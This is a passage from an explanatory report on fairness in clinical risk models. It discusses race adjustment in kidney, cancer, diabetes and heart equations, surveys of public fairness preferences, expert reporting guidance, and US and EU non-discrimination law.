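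Using cystatin C, another substance in the blood that rises as the kidneys fail, largely avoids this problem. Inker and colleagues found that equations using both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, had a smaller gap between groups and put more than 90% of estimates within 30% of the measured value in each group. *Race, genetic ancestry, and estimating kidney function in CKD* (2021) adjusted the creatinine equation for other factors that affect creatinine, such as body composition, but this did not eliminate the misclassification that came from removing race. With cystatin C, the median error for Black participants was 0.33 without a race term. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found the same average error of 1.8 units in both groups for equations that combine the two markers, though the estimate for Black participants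 was much less precise.

By contrast, the federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of European populations, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. The federation also recommends more use of cystatin C. If the American errors apply in Europe, this policy keeps estimates accurate for most patients but gives Black patients the largest error in the table.

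### Waiting for a transplant

An American patient can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated GFR falls to 20. *Modify waiting time for candidates affected by race-inclusive estimated glomerular filtration rate*, from the national transplant network OPTN, explains that the race term in some GFR equations could overestimate a Black candidate's GFR and so delay the start of their waiting time. OPTN banned equations with a race term in July 2022. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, OPTN also required hospitals from January 2023 to look for Black candidates whose estimate had been above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. A candidate whose old estimate was 22, but would have been 19 without the race term, could have their waiting time backdated to that test.

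Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after this change among 181,314 candidates, 31% of whom were Black. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 people by June 2025. The corrections totaled 51,061 years. The median was 1.7 years, which is large compared with the average wait of three to five years (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The policy was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, both for those listed before starting dialysis and for those listed after, according to Mass General Brigham's *National policy associated with increased kidney transplants for Black patients*.

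If the supply of kidneys stays the same, moving some people up the queue moves others down. ConsultantLive's *Rewriting race-based eGFR equation changed kidney transplant access* reports no significant change in transplants from deceased donors among non-Black or Hispanic candidates. But any loss would be spread over more than twice as many people, making it hard to detect.

It is unclear how accurate either equation is for Black patients near the transplant threshold of 20. The average errors in the table are weak evidence for this group, because the validation data that Inker and colleagues used included only 14 Black participants with a measured GFR below 30.

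### Recurrence of colorectal cancer

Doctors can use a patient's risk of recurrence after colorectal cancer surgery to decide how closely to monitor the patient. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients of a large health system in southern California. They trained models with and without race and ethnicity to predict recurrence within three years, and used a low threshold of 5% because a missed recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test. In the table, the last group includes Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the flag rates are approximate and calculated from the error rates, and net benefit is a percentage of the maximum any model could achieve.

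| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Flag rate without race | 72% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Flag rate with race | 67% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| Recurrences missed without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Net benefit without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
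| Net benefit with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

The model without race came close to demographic parity at this threshold, although it was not constrained to do so. It also missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among White patients. Its calibration was worst for Black patients, with a slope of 1.51. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means predictions are too close together, so they overstate the risk of low-risk patients and understate the risk of high-risk ones. Adding race brought the slope for Black patients to 1.09.

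Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by most measures, but their net benefit figures are less favourable. Adding race raised net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it for White and Black patients, and overall net benefit fell slightly, from 65.4% to 64.6%. For Black patients, the model with race identified roughly one more recurrence but also flagged about 47 more people who had none. At a 5% threshold, one extra true positive offsets only 19 false positives. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have been better still, with a net benefit of 67.5%.

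These differences depend on very few patients. Adding race led to about ten more missed recurrences among White patients and about ten fewer among everyone else. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* used this study as an example and calculated that a sample of this size has essentially no power to show that two groups have equivalent false-negative rates.

Khor and colleagues also trained a separate model for each racial group. These models had more equal rates of missed recurrences but ranked patients by risk less accurately in every group. The smaller groups probably had too few patients to train separate models.

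### Diabetes in UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without ethnicity in UK Biobank and found a clearer benefit from including it. The last column shows how much the model with ethnicity improved on referring nobody to the lifestyle programme. A gain of 55 is as good as preventing 55 cases of diabetes per 10,000 people, after subtracting the burden of unnecessary referrals.

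| Ethnic group | Share of participants | Diabetes within five years | Gain per 10,000, model with ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.1% | 6.2% | 55 |
| Black | 1.6% | 4.3% | 25 |
| Other | 1.8% | 3.2% | 11 |
| White | 94.3% | 2.0% | 7 |

Without ethnicity, the model underestimated risk in all three minority groups. Removing ethnicity reduced the gain for Asian participants by 32 (plausible range 16 to 49), which was more than half of their benefit from the programme. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues report that Black participants also did better when the model used ethnicity.

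The minority groups had most of the error because they made up so little of the data. A model without ethnicity fits one set of risks to everyone, and when 94% of participants are white, those risks will be close to those of the white participants. In the kidney study, nearly a third of the people in the development data were Black, and the two groups had errors of similar size.

However, including a group variable does not always matter. Adding neighbourhood deprivation to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' lung cancer model made no meaningful difference to any group, presumably because the other inputs already captured most of the information it could add.

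### The PREVENT heart equations

PREVENT does not use race, but an optional version adds a deprivation index for the patient's zip code. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* found the equations well calibrated across racial and ethnic groups. Gauen, Petito and colleagues, in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (2026), found a large error among people aged 30 to 39. They followed 161,202 people of that age in the same Californian health system as the colorectal study, and divided the average predicted risk of cardiovascular disease by the observed risk.

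| | People | Predicted ÷ observed risk | With deprivation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 20,137 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 83,347 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Black | 14,333 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| White | 43,385 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

PREVENT predicted only about half of the actual risk for Black adults, and including the deprivation index hardly helped. The equations ranked people by risk about equally well in every group, so comparing AUCs would not have revealed the underprediction.

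The statin thresholds are based on the risk of heart attack and stroke alone. For these outcomes, the ratio of predicted to observed risk for Black adults was 0.52. If this ratio also holds at higher scores, a Black patient in their thirties with a score of 2.6% has an actual risk of about 5%. Under the default thresholds, this patient would mainly receive advice on diet and exercise, even though their actual risk is high enough for a statin. But few people of this age have a risk near 5%. Over ten years, 1.4% of the Black adults developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% of the other groups.

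The study did not test a version of PREVENT with race, so it does not show how much of the error came from leaving race out. A race term fitted to adults of all ages might not have corrected an error specific to people in their thirties. The researchers also excluded three-quarters of members aged 20 to 39 because their measurements were missing or out of range. Doctors may test young adults mainly when they suspect a problem, so the young adults in the study may have been at higher risk than others their age.

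The effect on statin eligibility is similarly hard to attribute. Diao and colleagues estimated that the share of people who take or qualify for a statin fell more among Black adults than among White adults. The older equations were race-specific, but PREVENT also uses newer data and different inputs, so removing race explains only part of the change. Whether the change harms Black adults who no longer qualify depends on which equations estimated their risk correctly. If the older equations overestimated it, these adults avoid a drug they did not need.

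PREVENT leaves out race, but its predictions still aren't independent of race. One of its inputs is kidney function estimated with the 2021 equation, and this estimate is on average about 7.6 mL/min/1.73 m² lower for Black people than for non-Black people with the same measured kidney function.

### The case for using race

Supporters and critics of race adjustment mostly agree that race is a social category and that differences in risk often come from living conditions and access to care. They disagree about whether a model should use race when it improves predictions.

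One argument for including race is that the other inputs may be less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of colorectal cancer is normally associated with a higher risk. But Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know theirs (7.2% against 4.4%), even though they developed the cancer slightly more often.

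A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no difference among Black participants. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it lowers predicted risk too much for Black patients with no recorded family history. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, while the model with race was better calibrated for both.

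Including race in the model also changed who would have priority for screening. Black participants made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half of patients under the model with race, but 66.1% under the model without it. The model with race thus flagged about 54% of Black and 41% of White participants, while the model without race flagged about 48% and 55%. Removing race therefore reversed which group the model flagged more often, and would send more screening to White participants, who had less cancer.

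A more general argument comes from decision theory. A doctor can always ignore an extra piece of accurate information, so having it cannot make the best available decision worse on average. Khor and colleagues cite a 2022 article by the economist Charles Manski for the related concern that leaving out race could harm every group by making predictions less accurate. The argument depends on the model estimating the effect of race correctly. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that adding race may not help if the model fits chance patterns in the data or if the recorded outcome is biased.

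### The case against using race

Critics often point to a calculator introduced in 2007 for women considering a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It predicted a lower chance of success for African American and Hispanic women. Chakradeo and colleagues write that relying on it disproportionately steered non-White women towards further caesareans, which carry higher surgical risks and a slower recovery. These women's lower success rates probably reflected income, education and insurance. The calculator's developers removed race in 2021.

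Using race as a stand-in for another factor can be unfair to individuals. Suppose the chance of success is 80% for women with good insurance and 60% for the rest, and that 80% of group A but only 40% of group B have good insurance. A model that uses race but not insurance gives every woman in group A a 76% chance and every woman in group B a 68% chance. These scores are calibrated in both groups but wrong for every woman. A well-insured woman in group B gets a lower score than women in group A because of a disadvantage she does not have. If the groups are the same size, removing race gives everyone 72%, which is more accurate for her but less accurate for a woman in group B without good insurance, whose actual chance is 60%. The model has to include insurance to give both women the correct score.

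Chakradeo and colleagues also argue that building social disadvantages into an algorithm leaves them "hidden and legitimized". If hospitals give Black women poorer support in labour, these women will have a lower success rate, and a calculator that includes race will present the difference as a characteristic of the patient. Doctors may then offer fewer Black women the chance to try. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, since it only compares predictions with outcomes under existing care.

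Supporters and opponents of using race tend to choose examples in which it has opposite effects, and neither set of examples supports a general rule. In the diabetes and colorectal models, using race generally directed more care to minority patients, most of whom had a higher risk. In the 2009 kidney equation, it made Black patients look healthier and delayed their entry to the transplant queue. In the birth calculator, it counted against the treatment that many women would prefer.

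It may be most useful to ask, in each case, whether developers can replace race with whatever it stands for. Cystatin C served as such a replacement in estimating kidney function, and Khor and colleagues mention other models in which researchers replaced race without losing accuracy in any group. But zip-code deprivation did not correct PREVENT's predictions for young Black adults, and Zink and colleagues found that their results held after they added education, income and insurance. Gauen and colleagues suggest using social information about each patient as well as about their neighbourhood. They cite a study in which adding patient-level information to the version of PREVENT with the deprivation index modestly improved calibration for Black and White participants. Until such data exist, developers may have to choose, where the law allows it, between using race as a crude input and accepting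 a known error.

### How much health is at stake

Race affects a treatment decision only if it moves a patient's score across the threshold. Treating a patient whose risk is p changes their expected utility by (B + H) × (p − t), where B and H are the benefit and harm defined earlier and t is the threshold. So when including race corrects a decision, the gain is:

Gain from using race = (B + H) × the distance between the patient's risk and the threshold

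For the heart drug in the running example, B + H is 0.25 and the threshold is 10%. Suppose a patient's risk is 12% when the model uses race and 9% when it does not. Using race leads the doctor to treat, and the gain is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, equivalent to preventing five heart attacks per 1,000 such patients. The gain is zero for patients whom the doctor would treat either way, and for those so far below the threshold that no plausible correction would lead to treatment. Most patients are in one of these two groups. When the decision does change, the patient's risk is usually close to the threshold, where treating and not treating are almost equally good.

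As this reasoning suggests, the measured gains are small on average. In UK Biobank, the extra benefit to Asian participants was 32 per 10,000, but they were so few that this added only about 0.7 per 10,000 to the cohort-wide average. In the colorectal study of family history, adding race raised the overall AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613, and in the study of recurrence it slightly lowered overall net benefit.

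However, averages can hide a substantial loss for a particular group. That small cohort-wide figure was more than half of what Asian participants could gain from the diabetes programme. Small differences also matter more when a threshold controls access to something scarce and valuable. A difference of a few units in estimated GFR means little for most kidney patients, but around the transplant threshold of 20 it deprived thousands of Black candidates of more than a year of waiting-time credit.

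## Surveys, expert guidance and law

Public opinion, expert guidance and the law do not settle whether developers should choose demographic parity or calibration. In the best-known survey, most people's judgements matched demographic parity, but calibration was not an option. Experts who have reviewed clinical models are more cautious about parity and consider calibration desirable but hard to measure well. US and European discrimination law requires neither parity nor calibration.

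### Which algorithm looks more discriminatory

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, studied which definition of fairness best matches ordinary people's judgements. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, they recruited 100 people to judge algorithms that predict crime and another 100 to judge algorithms that predict skin cancer.

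Each question showed ten imaginary people, their race and sex, whether each had the outcome, and the yes/no predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. Participants chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory and explained why. Nobody answered more than 20 questions, because a program used each person's earlier answers to pick the next question. With randomly chosen questions, it would have taken at least 600 to identify the definition a person was following.

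The program compared four definitions. It matched a participant to one of them if it was more than 80% confident.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people flagged | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | Share of predictions that are wrong | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | Share of flagged people without the outcome | 2% | 0% |
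| Equal false-negative rates | Share of people with the outcome who are not flagged | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | | 14% | 24% |

This surprised the researchers, who had expected most people to favour equal accuracy in medicine and equal false-positive or false-negative rates in criminal justice. Support for parity was similar across sexes, races, age groups and political views, although the participants were younger and much more liberal than Americans overall.

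The survey could not test calibration because participants saw yes/no predictions, not probabilities. The closest option was equal false discovery rates, which means that a flag is equally reliable in every group. This is half of what sufficiency requires of a yes/no decision. The results therefore show that demographic parity matched people's judgements better than three measures of error did, but they don't show how it would compare with calibration.

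The design probably also favoured parity. The two algorithms in each question were equally accurate, so participants could choose the one with more equal flag rates without accepting more mistakes. Flag rates are also easier to see than error rates. One typical participant whose answers matched parity wrote, "It expected only black females to reoffend", which describes the predictions without mentioning who actually reoffended.

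To check whether parity was just easier to see than the other measures, Srivastava and colleagues ran a smaller test that gave participants all four measures already calculated. Parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the skin-cancer scenario. The paper describes both results as a majority, but 9 of 20 is less than half. The sample is too small to show that support fell, but the skin-cancer result looks less secure than the crime result.

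In another part of the study, people chose between algorithms that traded accuracy against equality. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of both. The third is less accurate than the first for both sexes, which makes it an example of levelling down. More people chose the first algorithm when it predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, so people seem less willing to give up accuracy for equality when mistakes could be fatal. However, the choice was about equal accuracy, so the results do not show what people would give up for equal flag rates.

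One participant asked in the feedback, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" That question, which the survey did not include directly, is close to the one that divides supporters of parity from supporters of calibration.

### Predicting who needs intensive care

In *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024) showed participants a more explicit trade-off. They analysed answers from 213 Americans, about half of them white. Each person saw one of three scenarios: a hospital model that predicts which patients need intensive care, face recognition for access to medical devices, or fraud detection in online renting.

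Participants first compared a model with equal false discovery rates to one with equal flag rates. The table shows an example from the intensive-care scenario. Participants saw the first two figures for each model, and the third can be calculated from them.

| | Caucasian patients | Non-Caucasian patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal false discovery rates** | | |
| Flagged for intensive care | 41% | 65% |
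| Flagged patients who do not need it | 35% | 35% |
| All patients who are flagged and need it | 27% | 42% |
| **Equal flag rates** | | |
| Flagged for intensive care | 53% | 53% |
| Flagged patients who do not need it | 24% | 45% |
| All patients who are flagged and need it | 40% | 29% |

In this example, switching to equal flag rates would correctly identify about 14 more Caucasian patients in every 100, and 13 fewer non-Caucasian patients. Many people would probably consider this the most important difference between the models, but participants could learn it only by multiplying the percentages in the charts. (The researchers varied at random which group the models put at a disadvantage, so other participants saw the reverse.)

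Participants then compared the model they preferred with a third, which had equal false omission rates, meaning that the share of unflagged patients who need intensive care is the same in both groups. A yes/no decision satisfies sufficiency when both false discovery rates and false omission rates are equal across groups. The experiment offered these two properties only in separate models, so participants could not choose a model that satisfied sufficiency, and no model was described as calibrated.

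Participants' ratings of how harmful each mistake was did not predict which model they preferred, although the researchers had expected people to want to equalise whichever mistake they considered most harmful. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants rated the harm to a patient of wrongly missing out on intensive care at 1.9, and the harm of receiving it unnecessarily at 1.1. Preferences also did not differ significantly between the three scenarios overall.

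Preferences differed between some subgroups. White participants leaned more towards equal false discovery rates in the intensive-care scenario than in the fraud scenario. When asked to choose between equal flag rates and equal false omission rates for intensive care, white participants worried about missed patients, while the others preferred equal flag rates. Haider and colleagues suggest that people who have experienced unequal health care may want a system that shares resources equally, even if some patients do not need them. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, and each comparison included few people.

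### Do people understand parity?

Preferences are hard to interpret if people misunderstand the options. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained demographic parity to 147 American adults as a rule for decisions such as hiring. If 40% of applicants were women, for example, women would have to receive 40% of the job offers. The researchers then asked nine questions about what the rule implied, including whether it always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it does not).

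The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Participants who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. About two-fifths of participants said they had answered at least partly from their own ideas of a fair decision instead of the rule, and they scored lower than the others. Some participants who appeared to support parity may therefore have had a different rule in mind.

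A second study gave each of 349 people one of four rules: demographic parity, equalised odds, equal false-positive rates or equal false-negative rates. People understood equal false-negative rates least well, and those with a university degree scored higher on average. Again, people who understood their rule better tended to dislike it more, but the correlation was only 0.11 and was calculated across all four rules together.

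The second correlation is weak, and education could affect both understanding and opinion, so the result doesn't establish that people reject parity once they understand it. Opinions about hiring also may not carry over to medicine. Parity may require an employer to pass over a better-qualified applicant or a hospital to pass over a sicker patient, and people may feel differently about the two. Still, the first study gives a reason to check whether people understand a rule before counting their opinions of it. Saha and colleagues worry that the people most exposed to biased algorithms may be the least able to object, if they have had less education and the rules are hard to follow.

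### When people know that groups differ

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked whether people still want equality when they know that a prediction is harder to make for one group. The study described a cancer prediction system for two groups, called Race A and Race B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three ways to build a single system for both:

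- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, people gave higher ratings to systems that treated the races equally. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. Participants rated it significantly fairer than a system that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over one that gave both the higher accuracy was less certain.

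Participants' views also depended on the apparent cause of the gap. When the race with better predictions had less training data, participants tended to accept the gap, perhaps because they inferred that outcomes for the other race were inherently harder to predict. When that race had more training data, ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. Participants seem to have objected more to gaps that a hospital could have avoided by collecting better data.

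Still, it is strange that people rated 88% for one race and 78% for the other as fairer than 88% for both, since raising the lower figure would help one race and harm nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a reference point and judged other systems by how far they departed from it. Some participants may also have doubted that the system could reach 88% for both races.

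According to the paper, people did not equate fairness with "simple statistical parity". In this study, parity means equal accuracy, so the result does not contradict the 2019 survey or show whether people want equal flag rates. The study did not test calibration either. The sample was unusual. The researchers recruited from a university's engineering and computing department, graduate residences and data science groups, and kept only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. Most rated their own knowledge of machine learning as above average.

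### What a preference can settle

The closest survey evidence on calibration comes from lending. In a study described by Haider and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues told people how likely two borrowers were to repay a loan and asked how to divide the money between them. People tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to each borrower's chance of repayment, a rule called "calibrated fairness". Despite its name, this rule concerns how to divide money, and a hospital with perfectly calibrated risk scores could still divide its beds in some other way.

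People surveyed in other fields have preferred still other criteria. Haider and colleagues cite one study in which people judging predictions of reoffending sided with ProPublica's view of COMPAS, and another in which people with a stake in child-protection systems preferred equalised odds. These preferences appear to depend heavily on the setting, the options and how researchers present them.

Surveys can inform the value judgements that a model requires, but they cannot settle questions of fact, such as whether a hospital's records miss half of one group's illnesses or whether parity would lead to more heart attacks. For example, the finding that people consider a missed intensive-care patient worse than an unnecessary admission is directly relevant to setting the threshold. Researchers could also ask people which factors should count as legitimate in conditional parity, or how much total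 benefit they would give up to help the worst-off.

A simple majority is a poor guide when groups disagree, since white participants could outvote the patients a policy is meant to protect. It would also help to tell participants the consequences of each policy before they answer. In the running example, researchers could explain that a single 10% threshold prevents 60 heart attacks, while flagging 40% of each group prevents 47.5, and show how many are prevented in each group.

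None of these four studies set out to survey doctors or patients facing the decision in question. Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three patients with type 2 diabetes to write questions that health workers can ask about an algorithm, such as who developed it and whether patients had wanted it. The aim was not to choose a fairness criterion. In one example, scores that track children's bowel disease often rate patients as "mild" even though they suffer from fatigue, which patients consider important. This complaint is about what the scores measure, so neither demographic parity nor calibration would address it.

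### What the Lancet Digital Health review recommends

Matos and colleagues give the most detailed expert advice on the two criteria in a review published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026. They screened 820 records, mostly from 2014 to 2024, and included 42 studies that described 63 fairness metrics. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care. They rated each metric as recommended under a stated condition, usable with caution, or inadvisable.

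| Metric | Advice | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | Use with caution | Flag rates matter for the decision, risk does not differ between groups, and the threshold is appropriate |
| Equal average scores | Use with caution | Risk does not differ between groups |
| Conditional demographic parity | Recommended with a condition | The legitimate factor and the group are not expected to interact |
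| Equal calibration | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of discrimination |
| Equal AUCs | Recommended with a condition | Add a comparison of calibration |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine the two error rates |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended with a condition | There is a clear clinical reason to use it |

The reviewers give parity and calibration the same rating, but for different reasons. They consider calibration across groups desirable in principle but find the literature unclear on how to measure it. They question whether parity is the right goal.

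The condition that risk should not differ between groups removes most of the conflict between demographic parity and calibration. It also rules out parity for many of the models discussed so far, including those for heart disease, diabetes and cancer recurrence.

The condition is difficult to apply when recorded outcomes may reflect unequal care. In this situation, Matos and colleagues also recommend metrics that do not use recorded outcomes, but a hospital cannot use unreliable records to check whether risk differs between groups. It needs outside evidence, such as population studies or routine screening.

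The review suggests that a metric of this kind might have exposed the bias in Optum's care-management algorithm before hospitals used it. Comparing flag rates among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses would have been much more informative than a simple comparison of flag rates, which would have missed the bias because the algorithm flagged Black patients more often. This supports the review's preference for conditional parity.

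### When conditional parity works

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the colorectal cancer study, for example, a recorded family history predicted cancer among White participants but not among Black participants. If a hospital treated family history as a legitimate factor, conditional parity would require equal flag rates for Black and White patients with the same recorded history, even though that history predicts risk differently in the two groups. The reviewers' condition excludes such cases.

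The condition may not be strict enough. Suppose that in group A, risk is 5% for patients without kidney disease and 30% for patients with it, while in group B the figures are 12% and 37%. Kidney disease adds 25 percentage points in both groups, so in this sense there is no interaction. But if the treatment threshold is 10%, doctors should treat patients without kidney disease in group B and not in group A, which conditional parity would forbid. Conditional parity fits medical need only if the legitimate factors account for any difference in risk between groups that would change who should be treated.

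An unexplained gap in flag rates can still be a useful warning. Matos and colleagues describe a model that helps decide which men should have a prostate biopsy. If the model flags men with the same known risk factors at different rates in different groups, its developers may have missed a risk factor or collected an unrepresentative sample. Developers can use conditional parity this way to find gaps to investigate, without having to force those gaps to zero.

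### Why calibration is hard to summarise in one number

A developer could measure equal calibration by comparing each group's average calibration error. The reviewers advise caution because the result depends on how analysts divide patients into bands of predicted risk, and the measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

The running example shows how misleading this can be. Giving everyone a score of 15% overestimates the average risk in group A by 5 percentage points and underestimates it in group B by the same amount. The average calibration error is therefore the same in both groups, and the score looks fair because the difference in error is zero. A calibration plot for each group would show that the errors run in opposite directions.

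Matos and colleagues also note that studies rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, although some groups are small. Without these intervals, a reader cannot tell a real difference in calibration or flag rates from chance. Studies should also report them for combinations of groups. A model could work well for women and for Black patients overall but poorly for older Black women, who may be too few for a reliable check.

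### What researchers use in practice

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of attempts to reduce bias in clinical algorithms. Most of the studies used American data. The review came out in June 2026 but covers studies only up to November 2022, because the researchers wanted to examine the field before large language models changed it.

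Sixteen of the studies compared some form of accuracy between groups, and eight used calibration. The review gives the number that used parity as nine in one place and eleven in another. Nine is probably correct, because the review's table lists nine different studies, two of which appear twice because they used more than one version of parity.

Thirty of the 35 studies reported that their methods reduced bias, but each study chose its own measure of success, and none tested its method in clinical care. No study asked patients or other affected people how large a reduction in bias would matter to them. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that researchers are less likely to publish failures.

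A method judged by how equal its flag rates are can count as a success even if it worsens calibration. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, the gap in flag rates between men and women almost disappeared, but calibration became much worse.

Some of the review's classifications are also questionable. For example, it lists the audit of Optum's algorithm among the studies that found no effect, although changing the predicted outcome removed most of the bias there. A count of "effective" methods is therefore weak evidence about which criterion to use.

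Gadhoumi and colleagues advise developers to choose metrics to suit the clinical setting, and do not recommend one criterion for all models. They warn that improving parity can reduce accuracy or create new disparities in other groups. They also want fairness checks to continue after a hospital starts using a model, because patients and medical practice change.

### What TRIPOD+AI asks developers to report

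TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline on what researchers should report when they publish a clinical prediction model. Chakradeo and colleagues write that it has helped make reporting on fairness mandatory. This is true only in the sense that a journal can require authors to follow the guideline. It does not govern which models hospitals may use.

Under the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, researchers should describe anything they did to address fairness, explain why, and report the model's performance in important subgroups. The guideline does not require them to satisfy demographic parity, calibration or any other criterion. A paper could comply even if it reported that its model was badly calibrated for one group. Matos and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI and similar guidelines treat fairness "with caution and minimal specificity", which they attribute partly to poor understanding of the metrics.

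Subgroup reporting is more useful for checking calibration than for checking parity. Researchers normally report how well predictions match outcomes, so they can repeat this for each group. They may not report flag rates, especially if they publish a risk score without recommending a threshold. A hospital that cares about parity would then have to calculate flag rates for its own patients.

### US rules on clinical decision tools

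Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed applying this ban explicitly to clinical algorithms in 2022 and issued a final rule in 2024. The relevant section, 45 CFR 92.210, covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart. As issued, it gives hospitals and other covered organisations three duties:

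- They must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The last two duties applied from May 2025. The department issued its first Section 1557 rule in 2016 and replaced it in 2020 and again in 2024, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on these details.

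The 2024 rule does not require equal flag rates or calibration within groups, or set a maximum gap for either. A hospital might use a calibration check to show that a tool is equally accurate for its patients, or use flag rates to decide which tools to investigate. Neither result would automatically settle whether the hospital had discriminated.

The second duty depends on a tool's inputs, so it covers the PREVENT heart equations, which use age and sex. A search for tools that use race would not have identified Optum's algorithm, because race was not one of its inputs. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that algorithm. If a hospital tried to achieve parity by setting a different threshold for each race, race would become part of the tool, and the hospital would have to consider whether the new thresholds were discriminatory.

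In 2020, Paulus and Kent mentioned a US bill that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to make companies assess the fairness and bias of algorithms that use personal information. A duty to assess fairness does not determine which definition of fairness to use.

### The four-fifths rule

The number that people most often associate with American discrimination law is the four-fifths threshold in the 1978 federal guidelines on employment. Regulators generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer's selection rate for one group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants, for example, hiring fewer than 40% of female applicants would fall below the threshold.

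Applied to a clinical model, this would be a looser version of demographic parity, since it allows some difference in flag rates. The running example would fail because group A's flag rate is a third of group B's, even though every patient's risk score is correct.

The test would also have wrongly suggested that Optum's algorithm disadvantaged White patients, because their flag rate was about 62% of Black patients' rate. The result depends on whether a flag counts as a benefit. If a flag were a burden, the test would compare the shares of patients who were not flagged, about 97% of White patients and 96% of Black patients, and the algorithm would pass easily.

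Matos and colleagues warn that the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to represent US law on disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group. In employment, a gap in selection rates is only the start of a case. The employer can argue that the practice is necessary for the job, and the other side can reply that a less harmful alternative would work as well. A hospital might similarly argue that its flag rates follow medical need. In April 2025, a presidential order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

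### Conditional parity and EU law

Matos and colleagues say that conditional demographic parity fits EU non-discrimination law because equality under that law depends on context. For example, under the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, which covers health care, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

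Conditional parity rests on similar reasoning, because it separates differences a hospital can justify from those it cannot. A gap that remains among patients with the same illnesses is harder to justify.

The fit is only approximate, because the directive does not list the factors that count as legitimate in medicine or set an acceptable gap, and a court would consider the facts of each case. The directive therefore does not require conditional parity, nor does it require overall parity or calibration. Good calibration could help a hospital argue that a difference in flag rates reflects medical need. But that argument would fail if the recorded outcome understates illness in the group that gets less care, even if the score matches the records well.
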